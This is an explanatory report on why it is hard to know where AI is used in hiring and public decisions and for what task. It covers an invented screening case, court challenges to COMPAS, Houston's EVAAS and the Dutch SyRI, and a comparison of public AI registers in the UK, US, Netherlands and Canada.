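# Where AI is used and for what task: why it is hard to know, and what outside inspection requires

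## What it means to know where AI is used

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that produce scores, predictions, rankings, text or decisions that people would otherwise produce. Employers use them to sort job applications, banks to assess requests for credit, and hospitals to read X-rays. The people affected can seldom tell. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) reports on focus groups with 33 UK job seekers. Most assumed that employers automate parts of hiring, but none could recall seeing any information about it while applying. They guessed from signs such as a very fast rejection or the same wording from several employers. The sample is small, and the researchers chose one of the four groups for its hostility to automation, so the study can't be used to estimate how common these views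 and experiences are among job seekers in general.

Regulators have a similar difficulty. In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted to question employers who used automated hiring tools but first had to find them. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings, staff searched the web, took employers' names from case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, and then read privacy notices and careers pages for further signs of the tools.

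"Where is AI used?" is really four questions, and an answer to one often leaves the others open:

1. Is AI present at all in the handling of this case?
2. Which system is it? A full answer gives the product, the model inside it and the version.
3. What task does the system do?
4. How much does its output weigh in the result?

In this report, a *deployment* means putting an AI system to use on a particular task in a particular setting, and a *use case* is one system applied to one task. The *developer* (the "provider" in EU law) builds a model or system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work, and the *affected person* is someone whose case, application or treatment the system influences.

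### One job application

In an invented case, Dana is one of 400 people who apply to a hospital group for a job as a scheduling clerk. A model developer has built a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text in reply to requests. A recruitment software vendor pays for access to the model and builds a screening product on it. The hospital group buys the product, and one of its recruiters manages the hiring for the clerk's job.

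The product puts four written questions to every applicant and gives each answer a mark out of 100. The language model marks the first two answers. A keyword rule marks the third, and a fixed formula turns the years of experience stated in the fourth into a mark. The product then adds the marks up, with a weight for each. Dana's total is

0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 73.

The recruiter has time to read 40 applications and opens the 40 with the highest totals. The lowest of those totals is 74, and Dana gets a rejection email.

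The table shows who could answer the four questions about her case.

| Party | Is AI present? | Which system? | What task? | How much weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows the vendor as a customer, not the hospital group | Knows its own model | Only what the vendor has disclosed | No |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Knows the weights in the total, not what the recruiter does with it |
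| Employer | Yes, though perhaps not every manager | Product name, perhaps not the model inside | As the vendor described it | Could work it out from its own records |
| Recruiter | Yes | Product name | Mostly | Knows her own habits, and may misjudge them |
| Dana | Can guess | No | No | No |

Researchers have described the same pattern of gaps in real hiring. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), employers choose and configure tools whose algorithms they cannot inspect, while vendors design the algorithms but can see little of the settings where customers use them. In *Information Flow* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA also noted that an employer may not know whether the training data resemble its own applicants, and that a developer may make inaccurate claims because it does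 not know the setting. Söderlund's doctoral thesis on EU law, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), notes that developers struggle to match their tests to real conditions when they do not know where their systems will be used.

People inside an organisation can also be unaware of how it uses AI. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building software with machine learning, mentions several reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool was rejecting many of the applicants for their vacancies.

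Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could audit the whole chain even if all of them cooperated. They base this on a review of literature and regulation, not a test, and the claim looks too strong if cooperation includes handing over records. Someone who collected the vendor's weights, the model's version and the hospital group's logs could answer the first three questions about Dana and most of the fourth, but in the invented case, as in most real ones, nobody has the job of collecting them.

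### How much the output weighs

The fourth question is the hardest, partly because "weight" can mean either how much the output counts in the score or how much it affects the result. The language model's marks carry 70 percent of the weight in Dana's total. A reasonable test of their effect on the result is to change only the output and see whether the result changes. Five more marks on Dana's second answer would have brought her to 74.5 and put her application in front of the recruiter. The same five marks for the applicant in third place would have changed nothing, since the recruiter was going to read that application anyway.

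So the weight given to the total differs between applicants within a single deployment. It was one consideration among several for the 40 applicants whose applications the recruiter read, but it decided the outcome for the other 360. The hospital group can truthfully state that a recruiter chooses whom to hire, even though nobody read Dana's application.

UK law attaches extra safeguards to automated decision-making, which the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) defines as a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no meaningful human involvement. Most of the 37 employers the ICO contacted thought their hiring was unlikely to meet that definition. After meetings, correspondence and some demonstrations of the tools, the ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making automated decisions. To fall outside the definition, employers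 needed human involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that they had the most trouble reconciling this with efficiency when rejecting people. The 16 in 37 figure cannot be used as an estimate for the economy, because the ICO chose employers that looked likely to use such tools and its summary, *Recruitment rewired*, describes the exercise as voluntary engagement and not an audit. The exercise does show that an employer can be wrong about how much weight AI tools carry in its hiring decisions, even when it is talking to its regulator in good faith.

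Recruiters also misjudge the role AI plays in their hiring decisions. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. Nearly all said they were in charge of hiring decisions. Yet one of them said of the applicants an AI agent had approved, "I can almost blindly move those 15%" to interview, and another saw no need to double-check the applicants her filter had removed. These are recollections from a small group who already used the technology, and the interviewers did not watch anyone at work. But the recruiters had good reason to stress their own control, which makes these admissions more believable.

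A product's design can have the same effect. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, worked with an independent auditor on a real recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. Recruiters would get a ranked list and could open each applicant's answers and scores, but could not edit a score. Departing from the ranking would take much more effort than accepting it. The assessment came before deployment, so the researchers inferred this risk from the design rather than observing it in use.

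### Knowing of a deployment and explaining a model

Knowing where AI is used and for what task is a different problem from knowing how a model gets from its input to its output, though people often call both "transparency". The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, separates the two. Under this principle, transparency begins with disclosing that AI is in use, and explainability means enabling the people affected to understand how the system arrived at an outcome.

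Dana could get an explanation of her score without learning that AI was used, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital group sends her the four marks and the four weights. She can recompute the 73, see that the second answer lowered her score the most, and dispute that mark, but the sheet doesn't mention a language model, so she still doesn't know that AI was used. If the group instead tells her only, "We use AI to help assess applications," she knows that AI was used but has nothing to dispute.

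The municipality's tool had both faults. Its recruiters could see every question, answer and score, but not whether a model or a person had given the score. The vendor passed some of the scoring to outside human assessors, who worked from the whole interview rather than one answer at a time. Applicants knew that AI would interview and evaluate them, but not that the chat program that asked the questions had no part in the scoring, or that a human assessor might score them instead. Brännström and colleagues' evidence about applicants came from only two people, who had encountered the tool as candidates elsewhere, but the interface itself shows what recruiters could see.

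The two problems also need different remedies. Researchers in explainable AI might one day give a complete account of why the language model gave Dana's second answer 60 marks and not 65. That account would not show that the recruiter stopped reading at the fortieth application. Much of the difficulty of explaining an outcome has nothing to do with AI. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that a person refused a credit card often cannot find out how the system reached that result, and that this can happen whenever data science is used in decisions.

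### Why the name of the model is not enough

If the hospital group disclosed the exact model behind its screening product, Dana could answer the second question but hardly the third. A large language model is a *general-purpose model*, which customers can use for many tasks its developer did not choose. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed asked ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description, another had it produce a shortlist, and a third had it put the jargon in job descriptions into plain words. All three could truthfully say "We use ChatGPT in recruitment", but only the first two used it to evaluate particular applicants.

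AI can influence a hiring decision before anyone applies. One recruiter had Gemini, Google's model, transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager and turn it into interview questions and scoring rubrics. He said they needed little further work. If Dana's recruiter had drafted the four screening questions that way, AI would have influenced her rejection even if a person had marked every answer.

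A single product can also contain several tasks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for developers who want to comply with EU law. It treats the score that matches a person to a job as an intermediate output and the ranking of applicants as the final one. Dana's score of 73 was respectable, but her application stayed closed because of the ranking.

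### Where "AI" begins

The first question would be the simplest of the four if everyone agreed on what counts as AI. Dana's total is a weighted sum, which is school arithmetic. If a committee at the vendor picked the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, most people would call it a scoring formula. If software had instead worked out the same weights from the records of past applicants and their outcomes, the arithmetic would be identical, but it would be a machine-learning model, because machine learning means fitting a system's internal numbers to examples. A language model is also made by machine learning, but it has billions of fitted numbers instead of four.

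Writers on the subject often deliberately avoid defining exactly what counts as AI. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses "AI" without specifying whether it means machine learning or some other technology, and gives readability as the reason. A law or a public list, however, needs a *scope rule*, a definition of which systems an organisation must list or disclose. Any scope rule will exclude some systems that have real effects.

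The ICO's test for an automated decision can produce odd results. The test doesn't depend on the technique, so a simple algorithm and a complex AI system can both make an automated decision. But the ICO excludes the yes-or-no questions that employers put at the start of a form, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. It reasons in its *Key findings* that a fixed rule of this kind doesn't evaluate the person and so doesn't make a decision. That is defensible for the right to work, but the exclusion also covers yes-or-no questions about skills that an employer considers essential. An applicant who answers "no" to one of these is rejected as surely as Dana was.

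### Three remedies

Governments, regulators and campaigners have mostly pursued three ways of finding out where AI is used and for what task. A *register* is a published list of AI systems or use cases. A *notice* tells an affected person that AI is being used on them or their case. *Oversight access* is what an outside examiner may see, run, ask and publish about a system and its use. NTIA distinguishes information that organisations "push" out from information that others "pull" from the systems. Registers and notices push information out, while oversight access lets examiners pull it.

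A register would help Dana if the hospital group were a public body required to publish its uses of AI. Before applying, she could look up the entry and learn the product's name and that it screens applicants. The entry would describe the deployment in general, so it would not show what happened to her own application. Its description of how much weight the product's output carries would be only as accurate as the hospital group's own understanding.

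A notice would tell the applicant about her own case while she could still ask for a person to review it. It has the same weakness, though, because it depends on how much weight the employer thinks the tool carries in the decision. The ICO found that many employers gave applicants no proper information about automated decisions because they did not believe they were making any. The regulator also thought that candidates would know about the tools because they were a visible part of the process. That may be true of a chat interview or an online game. It fits less well with the focus groups, where job seekers did not know at what stage employers had used automation, and an applicant cannot see software score her CV after she submits it.

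With oversight access, an examiner could obtain the vendor's weights, the version of the language model and the log of which applications the recruiter opened. The examiner could quickly answer Dana's fourth question from the log. Söderlund argues that enforcement of EU technology law depends on this kind of transparency, towards authorities and not individuals, though she adds that much depends on the authorities' independence and resources. Dana would see none of the material. She would get whatever the examiner was free to publish, and perhaps a second reading of her application, if the examiner had the power to order one.

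## Lawsuits, records requests and a city task force, 2016 to 2020

Public bodies were easier to investigate than employers like Dana's because they owe people a fair procedure before taking away their liberty or jobs, and because US states give the public a right to request government records. Between 2016 and 2020, defendants, teachers, campaigners and researchers used such rights to find and inspect the algorithms behind public decisions. New York City also set up a task force to study its own algorithms.

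### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed that he had driven the car during a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a background report on him with scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff decide on supervision and treatment. COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: that he would reoffend before trial, that he would reoffend at all, and that he would reoffend violently. All three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

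Loomis knew that the judge had a score, what it predicted and that a program called COMPAS had produced it. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), his copy of the report showed three bars and a list of 21 questions with answers, such as 12 previous arrests. It did not show how COMPAS weighed the answers or turned them into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. On the day of the ruling, Citron wrote in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Loomis certainly had notice of the score, but that how the company came up with it was a mystery.

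Loomis argued that defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and that he could not test a score without knowing how it worked. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers and offer other facts to show the scores were wrong, and that the judge had seen the same copy he had. This answers only part of his argument, because Dana could confirm all four of her marks and still miss an error in the weights. Because the method was secret, the two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted gender as a risk factor in itself, while the state believed it only compared men with men and women with women. The court never established who was right, and held that using gender was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate.

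The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing, with limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The court also required a written warning in every background report that includes COMPAS scores. It has to tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the method secret;
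- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether they overrate the risk of minority offenders;
- nobody has yet validated them for Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

The outcome depended heavily on how much weight the judge had given the scores. He said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given them little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Anyone with the records could run this kind of test on Dana's marks, but here only the judge whose sentence was under challenge could do it, by imagining the case without the scores.

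The justices did not understand the program either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She said the court "needed all the help it could get" and had made a mistake in refusing Northpointe's request to file a brief about the program.

Journalists at ProPublica had meanwhile tested COMPAS scores without seeing the method, using data on 10,000 defendants in one Florida county. They concluded that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A test like this can measure how often the scores are wrong across a population, but a defendant can't use it to find out whether his own score contains a mistake.

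### Teacher ratings in Houston

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The result, divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it), gave an index:

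Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

The index then determined which of five ratings a teacher received. For example, a hypothetical teacher with a score of −3.00 and a standard error of 1.50 has an index of −2.00, which earns the second-lowest rating. With the same standard error, a score of −3.02 gives an index of −2.01 and the lowest rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between results this close. But the rating could have serious consequences, since the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

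Nine teachers and their union sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the district gave teachers a general description of the method, guidance on reading their reports and a list of the students whose results counted. SAS kept its algorithms and software secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores it received. The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score. The teachers' expert tried and also failed, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

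Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because correcting one teacher's data would have required the district to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind every other teacher's score.

In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He followed an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had overturned their dismissals for drug use because they could not have their urine samples retested. In his view, a public body that bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for its employees to check has to give up the policy, but the company can keep its secrets. He did not order SAS to disclose anything. He rejected the other claims, including that the scores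 had no rational link to good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

The two sides then settled. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. No court ruled on whether a particular teacher's score was wrong.

Houston's case differed from Loomis's largely because there was better evidence of how much the score counted. Houston's lawyers also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. But the district's written policy made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and from 2012 to 2014 student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. Education Week (2017) notes that the district could dismiss teachers based on those appraisals. Smith could read the policies and did not have to rely on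 anyone's account of their own thinking.

### Fraud detection in the Netherlands

Unlike Loomis and the Houston teachers, the people SyRI singled out might not know that a program had assessed them. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for detecting benefits fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files on matters such as people's work, taxes, property and housing. When the analysis marked a person or company as worth investigating, the minister sent a *risk report* to the bodies that had made the request.

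Government teams used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014. The Hague District Court (2020) lists five more from 2015 on, most in particular neighbourhoods of Rotterdam and other towns. The minister kept a register of risk reports, and people could ask what it held about them. But the rules did not require anyone to notify them individually, so they would think to ask only if they already suspected something.

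In this case, the government itself withheld the risk model and its indicators from both the public and the court, arguing that people who knew them could adapt their behaviour. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used techniques such as deep learning, a form of machine learning with many layers of fitted numbers, and without the model the judges could not determine exactly what SyRI was.

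In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". According to a University of Antwerp summary, the fault lay in the section of the law that authorised the analysis, which did not describe the model or give any insight into it. Privacy First, one of the claimants, stressed the court's point that citizens could neither foresee the intrusion nor defend themselves against it.

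Most of the claimants were campaign groups, joined by a trade union and two writers. They challenged the law as a whole, so nobody had to prove that SyRI had flagged them, which would have been difficult for people who received no notice. The Dutch government lost the case because of its secrecy, whereas Northpointe's secrecy in Wisconsin had led only to a warning in the judge's papers.

A separate Dutch affair showed that officials could know as little about a model's scores as the people they investigated. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error and fraud. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality, and that the staff got no information about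 why an application had scored high. They therefore could not tell parents why their applications had been picked.

The model was only part of the affair, since officials also started fraud investigations without it and strict rules made parents repay large sums over small errors. The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. The affair also strengthened the case for the public algorithm register that the Netherlands later set up.

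### Asking for the records

Lawsuits are slow, and somebody has to know enough to bring one. A records request is cheaper and needs no injured party. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), US law professors Brauneis and Goodman tested how much such requests could reveal. They chose six widely used and well-reviewed prediction programs, including products of companies, non-profits and partnerships between universities and private firms, and filed 42 requests in 23 states. They wanted to learn what policy judgments each program contained, and whether they could assess its usefulness and fairness.

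Brauneis and Goodman almost never got the information they needed. The exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses one of the programs to screen reports of child neglect. The county supplied the factors, their weights and a substantial account of how the tool was developed. Some refusals elsewhere relied on trade secrecy, which Brauneis and Goodman thought agencies and vendors claimed too broadly. But they considered missing records a bigger obstacle. Records laws cover only records that exist and that the agency holds, and often the agency had never written down what it wanted the program to achieve or how well it worked, or had never obtained from the vendor an account of how it was built.

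Because trade secrecy was only part of the problem, stronger disclosure laws would not be enough to solve it. Brauneis and Goodman asked governments to create records of a program's purpose, use and testing, and to make vendors hand over enough information for the agency to understand what it had bought. They thought that agencies could usually become far more open without publishing source code. Their method can't find programs that nobody outside the agency has heard of, because it relies on requests about known programs, six of which they picked in advance.

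*Is It Just Dumb Luck* (2024) reviews public records laws and court cases on technologies such as licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. It reports that officials still regularly use exemptions to refuse requests, often citing law enforcement, even in states that define public records broadly.

### New York City's task force

New York City tried to get the same information from inside government. Local Law 49 called for a task force of city officials and outside experts to advise on how agencies should use *automated decision systems*. AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical review of the process, describes the task force as the first of its kind in the United States. Some of the systems were publicly known, and PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) mentions the child welfare agency's risk assessments and the classification of inmates in city jails. But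 nobody had a full list, and the task force finished in November 2019 without producing one.

One reason is that the law never required a list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Detecting and Mitigating Potential Bias in Automated Decision Systems* (2019) describes the law's purpose as developing criteria for finding, assessing and correcting decisions that fall disproportionately on people of a particular race, age, gender or religion. An earlier version of the bill would have made agencies publish source code, but the council settled for recommendations. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) states that its work was advisory and that the law did not oblige agencies to comply. Its members served as volunteers for 18 months and had no power to demand anything. The law also protected proprietary information and police operations from disclosure.

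Task force members also could not agree on what counted as an automated decision system. The law covered computerised algorithms that agencies use to make or help make decisions. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that adds up points. A narrow reading would let an agency leave out a system by calling it an aid to staff. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that the final document found no quick answer even to how to define these systems. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) complains that members never settled the definition and that the city was not open about which systems it used.

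The two problems made each other worse, because agencies could not say which of their systems belonged on a list without a scope rule, and members had to debate that rule in the abstract without real examples. The chairs' narrow reading of their mandate added to the difficulty. In comments to the task force, the AI Now Institute (2019) urged them to interpret the mandate more liberally and to include concrete recommendations that the city could act on at once.

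AI Now and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project both campaign for tighter oversight, which is a reason for some caution about their view of the city's motives. The outcome is easier to check. StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report* describes a 36-page document of broad suggestions, led by a proposal for a central office to guide agencies. The mayor announced a new post of algorithms management and policy officer. New Yorkers still had no list they could check to see whether a system was used in their own case.

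### Whether seeing is enough

Much of this work assumed that outsiders who could see an algorithm could hold somebody to account for it. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), challenged that assumption. They set out ten limits of transparency, and several of them fit the cases above:

- Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. New York's task force could have published a perfect list and still had no authority to change a single system.
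- An organisation can hide what matters by releasing too much.
- Access does not guarantee understanding. Houston's teachers had an expert who examined parts of the code and still could not reproduce a score.
- A system changes over time, so an inspection may describe a version that is no longer in use.

They also argued that an algorithm's effects come from people, institutions and software acting together. The COMPAS code would not have shown what a judge in La Crosse County did with three high scores. An examiner would therefore have to study the program as well as the whole arrangement around it, and ask who can change that arrangement. This is a strong objection to treating the release of source code as the goal. The records study also supports it, since agencies most often lacked an account of purpose and performance.

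The objection is weaker against efforts to find out where a system is in use. A person can contest a decision without understanding the algorithm behind it, but nobody can contest the use of a system without knowing that it exists. Smith let the teachers' claim proceed because they couldn't check their scores, and the Hague judges ruled against SyRI without seeing its risk model. Loomis could appeal because the scores were attached to a report that he had a right to read. A resident of a Rotterdam neighbourhood covered by SyRI could ask the ministry for her risk report, but only if she knew that such reports existed.

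## Public registers of government AI since 2020

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish registers of the algorithms they used. Unlike a records request, a register lets people discover systems they have never heard of, but only if the public body has listed them.

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes how quickly algorithm registers spread. The UK launched a standard form for describing public-sector algorithms in 2021, and the Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. By 2024 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, had counted 69 active repositories worldwide. Cath and Jansen objected in 2022 that the first registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki, listed mostly uncontentious office uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The same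 criticism applies to many later registers.

Most governments still don't require a register of their AI use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a compulsory list of use cases, and another ten had a voluntary one.

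### How a system reaches a register

Suppose a UK department uses software to turn the handwriting on paper application forms into text. The UK has published detailed instructions for its register, so we can trace how a record of this software would get from the department to the public website.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out a duty to list algorithmic tools, in force since 6 February 2024. The duty covers all departments, along with agencies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. The standard is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, though some councils and police forces have published records anyway. The duty is a government policy rather than a law, and the pressure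 to comply is mild. A body seeking approval for higher-risk technology spending must explain how it meets the commitment, but answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

The US government's duty to tally its AI uses each year has a firmer legal basis. It began with an executive order in the last days of the first Trump administration, and Congress made it law in 2022, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

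The department then has to decide whether its software falls under the scope rule. The UK rule covers an algorithmic tool that either

- has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or
- interacts directly with the general public.

The handwriting software probably meets the first test, because misreading an applicant's handwriting may reduce their chance of success. The same software falls outside the rule when archivists use it to digitise old documents. The rule therefore applies to uses rather than products, which suits general-purpose models. It excludes tools that have not yet reached a pilot, forecasts of overall demand for a service, and civil servants' ad hoc use of assistants such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

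Whether a tool has "significant influence" depends on how much its output weighs in the result, a question employers struggled to answer for the ICO. But the UK policy sets a lower bar than the legal definition of an automated decision. It covers any tool that meaningfully assists a decision, and it mentions sorting and scoring within a wider process. If Dana's hospital group came under this rule, it would have to list its screening product even if a recruiter carefully read every application.

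Other scope rules depend on the technique a system uses. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU definition of AI give linear and logistic regression, two basic ways of fitting a formula to past data, as examples of what is not AI. Dana's four weights could come from such a regression. A register that adopted the EU definition might leave out a simple formula that decides who gets a benefit while listing a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The UK avoids much of this problem by including statistical models, but its definition still requires "complex algorithms" without setting a threshold for complexity.

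Next, somebody has to find the tools. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a phased rollout from March 2024, in which each organisation has to map every tool within scope. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives this job to a single named contact in each central department. If the team that runs the handwriting software thinks of it as a scanner, nobody starts a record, and readers cannot tell from the published list that anything is missing.

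Once the contact has found the software, a lead fills in the form with help from the software's users, the data scientists and the supplier. The first part describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. The second gives journalists, campaigners and other public bodies more detail, including who is accountable for the tool and what the supplier did. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record after collecting the information. If a supplier hesitates, the guidance suggests going through the questions with it to show that they require a general picture, not trade secrets.

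The record may then need approval from ethics, legal and communications staff and from senior managers. To decide what to withhold, the department considers how it would answer a Freedom of Information Act request for a complete internal version. If it would release everything, it publishes everything. If it would black out some passages, it removes them or describes them more generally. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. The policy says this last case should be rare, but readers of the register cannot check how often it happens. The policy also says that departments should not claim commercial confidentiality too freely, and that companies selling tools that affect the public should be comfortable with this much openness.

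The lead sends the approved record to the central team, which uploads it. Visitors to the public page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, can filter the entries by organisation, function, region and phase. US agencies post their own inventories, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later combines into one file. For the 2025 round, internal guidance gave agencies until 4 November to submit their lists and until 2 December to post them. The first deadline fell during a government shutdown, and agencies began posting only in January 2026.

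The final step is to keep the entry current. When the UK department stops using its handwriting software, the team should submit a new version with the phase changed to "Retired", so that an applicant who was turned down while the software was in use can still find the entry. The US list comes out once a year, so an agency can start or drop a use in between without the published file changing.

### Four national lists

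The US, UK, Dutch and Canadian governments made different choices at these steps, and those choices affect their totals. The US, UK and Dutch totals below come from Das and Guha, who collected their data in mid-2026. The Canadian total comes from *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), which analysed Canada's entire federal register.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Canada |
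|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | Executive order under the first Trump administration; statute since 2022 | Standard in 2021; compulsory for central government since 2024 | December 2022 | November 2025 |
| Entries | 3,611 for 2025 | 133 | 1,507 | 409 |
| Stages included | Before deployment to retired | Pilot, in use, retired | Mostly in use; earlier stages optional | Development, in use and others |
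| Main gaps | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, most research | Internal tools with no public effect | More than half of municipalities had entered nothing, by a 2024 study | 42 of over 200 federal bodies appear |

Much of the 27-fold gap between the US and UK registers comes from their scope rules, so it doesn't show how much more AI the US government uses. About 86 percent of the systems on Canada's register are for the government's own employees, and many of these, such as internal chatbots and drafting tools, would fail both parts of the UK test. Registers also differ in how many of their listed systems are in use. Canada's has more than a quarter as many entries as the Dutch one, but only 39 percent of them (about 160 systems) are in production, while 91 percent of the Dutch entries (roughly 1,370) are operational.

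Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The US total rose 69 percent, from 2,133 entries for 2024 to 3,611 for 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425. A NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now including research uses it had not reported before. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51 percent, but that includes a 330 percent jump at the Department of Energy, whose total had also swung in earlier years as officials changed which research they counted. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflected greater use, better reporting and NASA's increase.

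The UK register grew when publication became compulsory. It had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a later total of 125. In December 2025 the Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, announced that departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. The Service's *Working in the open* calls this "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. That is too generous, because the milestone did not cover arm's-length bodies, many of which deal with the public every day, and a department can meet it without having found all of its tools.

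### What the entries contain

Das and Guha's comparison is the broadest so far. They gathered 8,368 records from 14 national lists and two international repositories, which together cover 72 countries. They matched each list's columns to 23 common fields. For instance, "human review required" and "human intervention" both counted as information on human involvement.

All 16 lists had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Fifteen gave the type of technology, and 14 had a description and the stage the system had reached. The fields that would help someone dispute a result were much rarer:

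- Only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal.
- Only the US and Dutch lists had one for risks.
- Only France and the Netherlands had one for the system's legal basis.
- Only France and the US had one for outside evaluation.

These counts probably miss part of the UK register. Das and Guha found its records almost 100 percent complete, which suggests that they collected only the short searchable labels. The full UK template also has questions about risks and appeals. Even if those questions were counted, most of the lists would lack fields for risks and appeals.

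Das and Guha distinguish lists that lack a field, such as one for appeals, from lists that have the field but leave it blank. Of the list and field combinations they could check, 61.5 percent were complete for every record, and 12.8 percent were complete for fewer than half of the records. The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but the lowest average completion, at 54.9 percent. Argentina had five fields and Singapore had eight, and both filled in all of them.

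A ranking by completion would put the US last, which seems unfair because an average US entry has about 11.5 of the common fields filled in (21 × 0.549), more than a complete entry from Singapore or Argentina. But the blanks are not spread evenly, and the fields that US agencies often left empty included the one for appeals, which no other list in the data had.

Das and Guha also looked for signs that governments were settling on a common form. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of fields in both by the number in at least one. The average was 0.53. Lists adopted within two years of each other scored 0.540, against 0.504 for those further apart, but this difference could be due to chance. Chile and Colombia had the most similar lists, but the next closest pair was Mexico's and a European repository. These overlaps can't show whether officials copied from each other, since two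 governments might choose the same obvious fields independently.

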